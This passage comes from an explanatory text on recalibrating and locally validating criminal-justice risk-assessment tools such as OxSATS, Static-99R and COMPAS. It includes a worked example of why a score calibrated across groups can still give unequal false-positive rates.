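Lagerberg and colleagues recalibrated OxSATS in much this way, and the O:E rose from 0.57 to 1.00. That result was almost guaranteed, because they tested the correction on the same people they had used to calculate it. A test on later patients or at another English hospital would be more convincing. The C-index stayed the same because the recalibration did not change how patients ranked by predicted risk.

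If a tool ranks local people badly, it needs new information or new weights. Sivak and colleagues built a second version of FoVOx that added predictors such as treatment with the drug clozapine. Its C-index was .72 after a correction for overfitting, compared with .69 for the old version in a slightly different group of patients. Adjusting the old version's intercept could not have produced this modest gain.

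An agency that corrects the rates also has to reconsider its cut-offs. If the base rate halves, a board that detains people whose risk is at least 50% should start detaining at band 8 instead of band 7.

The usual measures of classification can make a good correction look harmful. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the ADNEX model, its probabilities became more accurate, but summary measures of classification at the 10% threshold, such as the share of women classified correctly, mostly got worse. These measures don't account for the fact that missing a cancer does much more harm than a false alarm.

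### Groups with different rates

A single correction for everybody can't fix a tool that overstates risk for some groups and understates it for others. In Quebec, for example, risk was overstated for older people and understated for younger ones. Craik and colleagues found the same pattern in a tool for predicting serious non-sexual violence. Its overall stated rate was within 0.1 percentage points of the observed rate of 1.6%, but it understated the rate for Black people by 0.96 points and for people of mixed ethnicity by 1.22 points, and it overstated the rate for women by 0.28 points. Correcting each group separately would fix these averages, but it would change how people in different groups rank relative to each other and require officials to use ethnicity in a forecast.

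The observed rates can mislead too, because they count only offences that led to a conviction or caution. If police detect more of the offences in one group, its observed rate will be higher even when its behaviour is the same. Lee and Hanson warn that some immigrant groups, by contrast, seem to reoffend unusually rarely because the authorities have deported many of their members. When researchers left out deported men, the rates for Latino men became comparable with the Static-99R norms.

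A score can be perfectly calibrated in two groups and still produce different error rates in each. Suppose a tool gives everyone a risk of either 20% or 60%, and both figures are correct in both groups. Group A has 600 people at 60% and 400 at 20%, while Group B has 200 at 60% and 800 at 20%. A court flags everyone rated 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 280 of 1,000 (28%) |
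| Flagged people who reoffend | 360 of 600 (60%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Non-reoffenders the court flags | 240 of 560 (43%) | 80 of 720 (11%) |
| Reoffenders the court misses | 80 of 440 (18%) | 160 of 280 (57%) |

Among people who would not have reoffended, those in Group A are almost four times as likely to be flagged as those in Group B. To raise Group B's false-positive rate to 43%, the court would have to flag about 286 people in Group B whose risk is only 20%, while flagging no one in Group A with the same risk.

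This was the issue in the dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used on defendants. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, the tool had rated about 45% of Black people as medium or high risk, but only about 23% of white people. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that defendants with the same rating reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. Both findings can be true at once. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why with an equation that links the error rates to a group's base rate, p:

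false-positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × sensitivity

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they can't have both the same false-positive rate and the same sensitivity, unless every flagged person reoffends. In the example, the equation gives a false-positive rate of 0.79 × 0.67 × 0.82, or 43%, for Group A and 0.39 × 0.67 × 0.43, or 11%, for Group B.

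Two groups can have unequal false-positive rates even when the 60% forecast is accurate for both. Needless detention then falls more heavily on one group, which a court or legislature may find unacceptable. If the true rate were 60% in Group A but only 40% in Group B, the forecast would mislead the court about every flagged member of Group B.

### What local data would show

Daniel's board could have a perfect score sheet and still get a misleading forecast for several reasons. Each requires a different comparison.

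| Why the forecast is wrong | What to look for in local records |
|---|---|
| The local base rate differs | An O:E far from 1 |
| High and low forecasts are too extreme | A calibration slope well below 1 |
| The tool misjudges people like Daniel | A separate calibration curve for men of his age or background |
| The board uses the score long after release or sentence | Outcomes by months already spent without an offence |
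| The items no longer predict violence | A lower AUC than in the original sample |

The local records must use the same outcome and follow-up period as the manual. They also have to include men at every level of risk, not only those a board chose to release.

Many agencies have not done this work. The Dutch inspectors found faults in OxRec's software, and also found that OxRec and three tools for sexual offending, including the Static-99R, relied on outdated data from other settings and populations. The probation service had no clear policy for validating the tools, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid. The inspectors recommended validating them regularly and retraining OxRec periodically.

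For a full check, Van Calster and colleagues cite early advice to include at least 100 to 200 people with the outcome. About 6.7% of the men in the routine Static-99R samples reoffended sexually within five years, so a similar jurisdiction would need to follow 1,500 to 3,000 men for five years. Smaller places would have to pool their records. But a large error can be detected with far fewer cases. If nine of 50 local men in band 5 were violent again, the 95% interval for their rate would run from 10% to 31%, and the board would have good reason to stop using 35% for Daniel.
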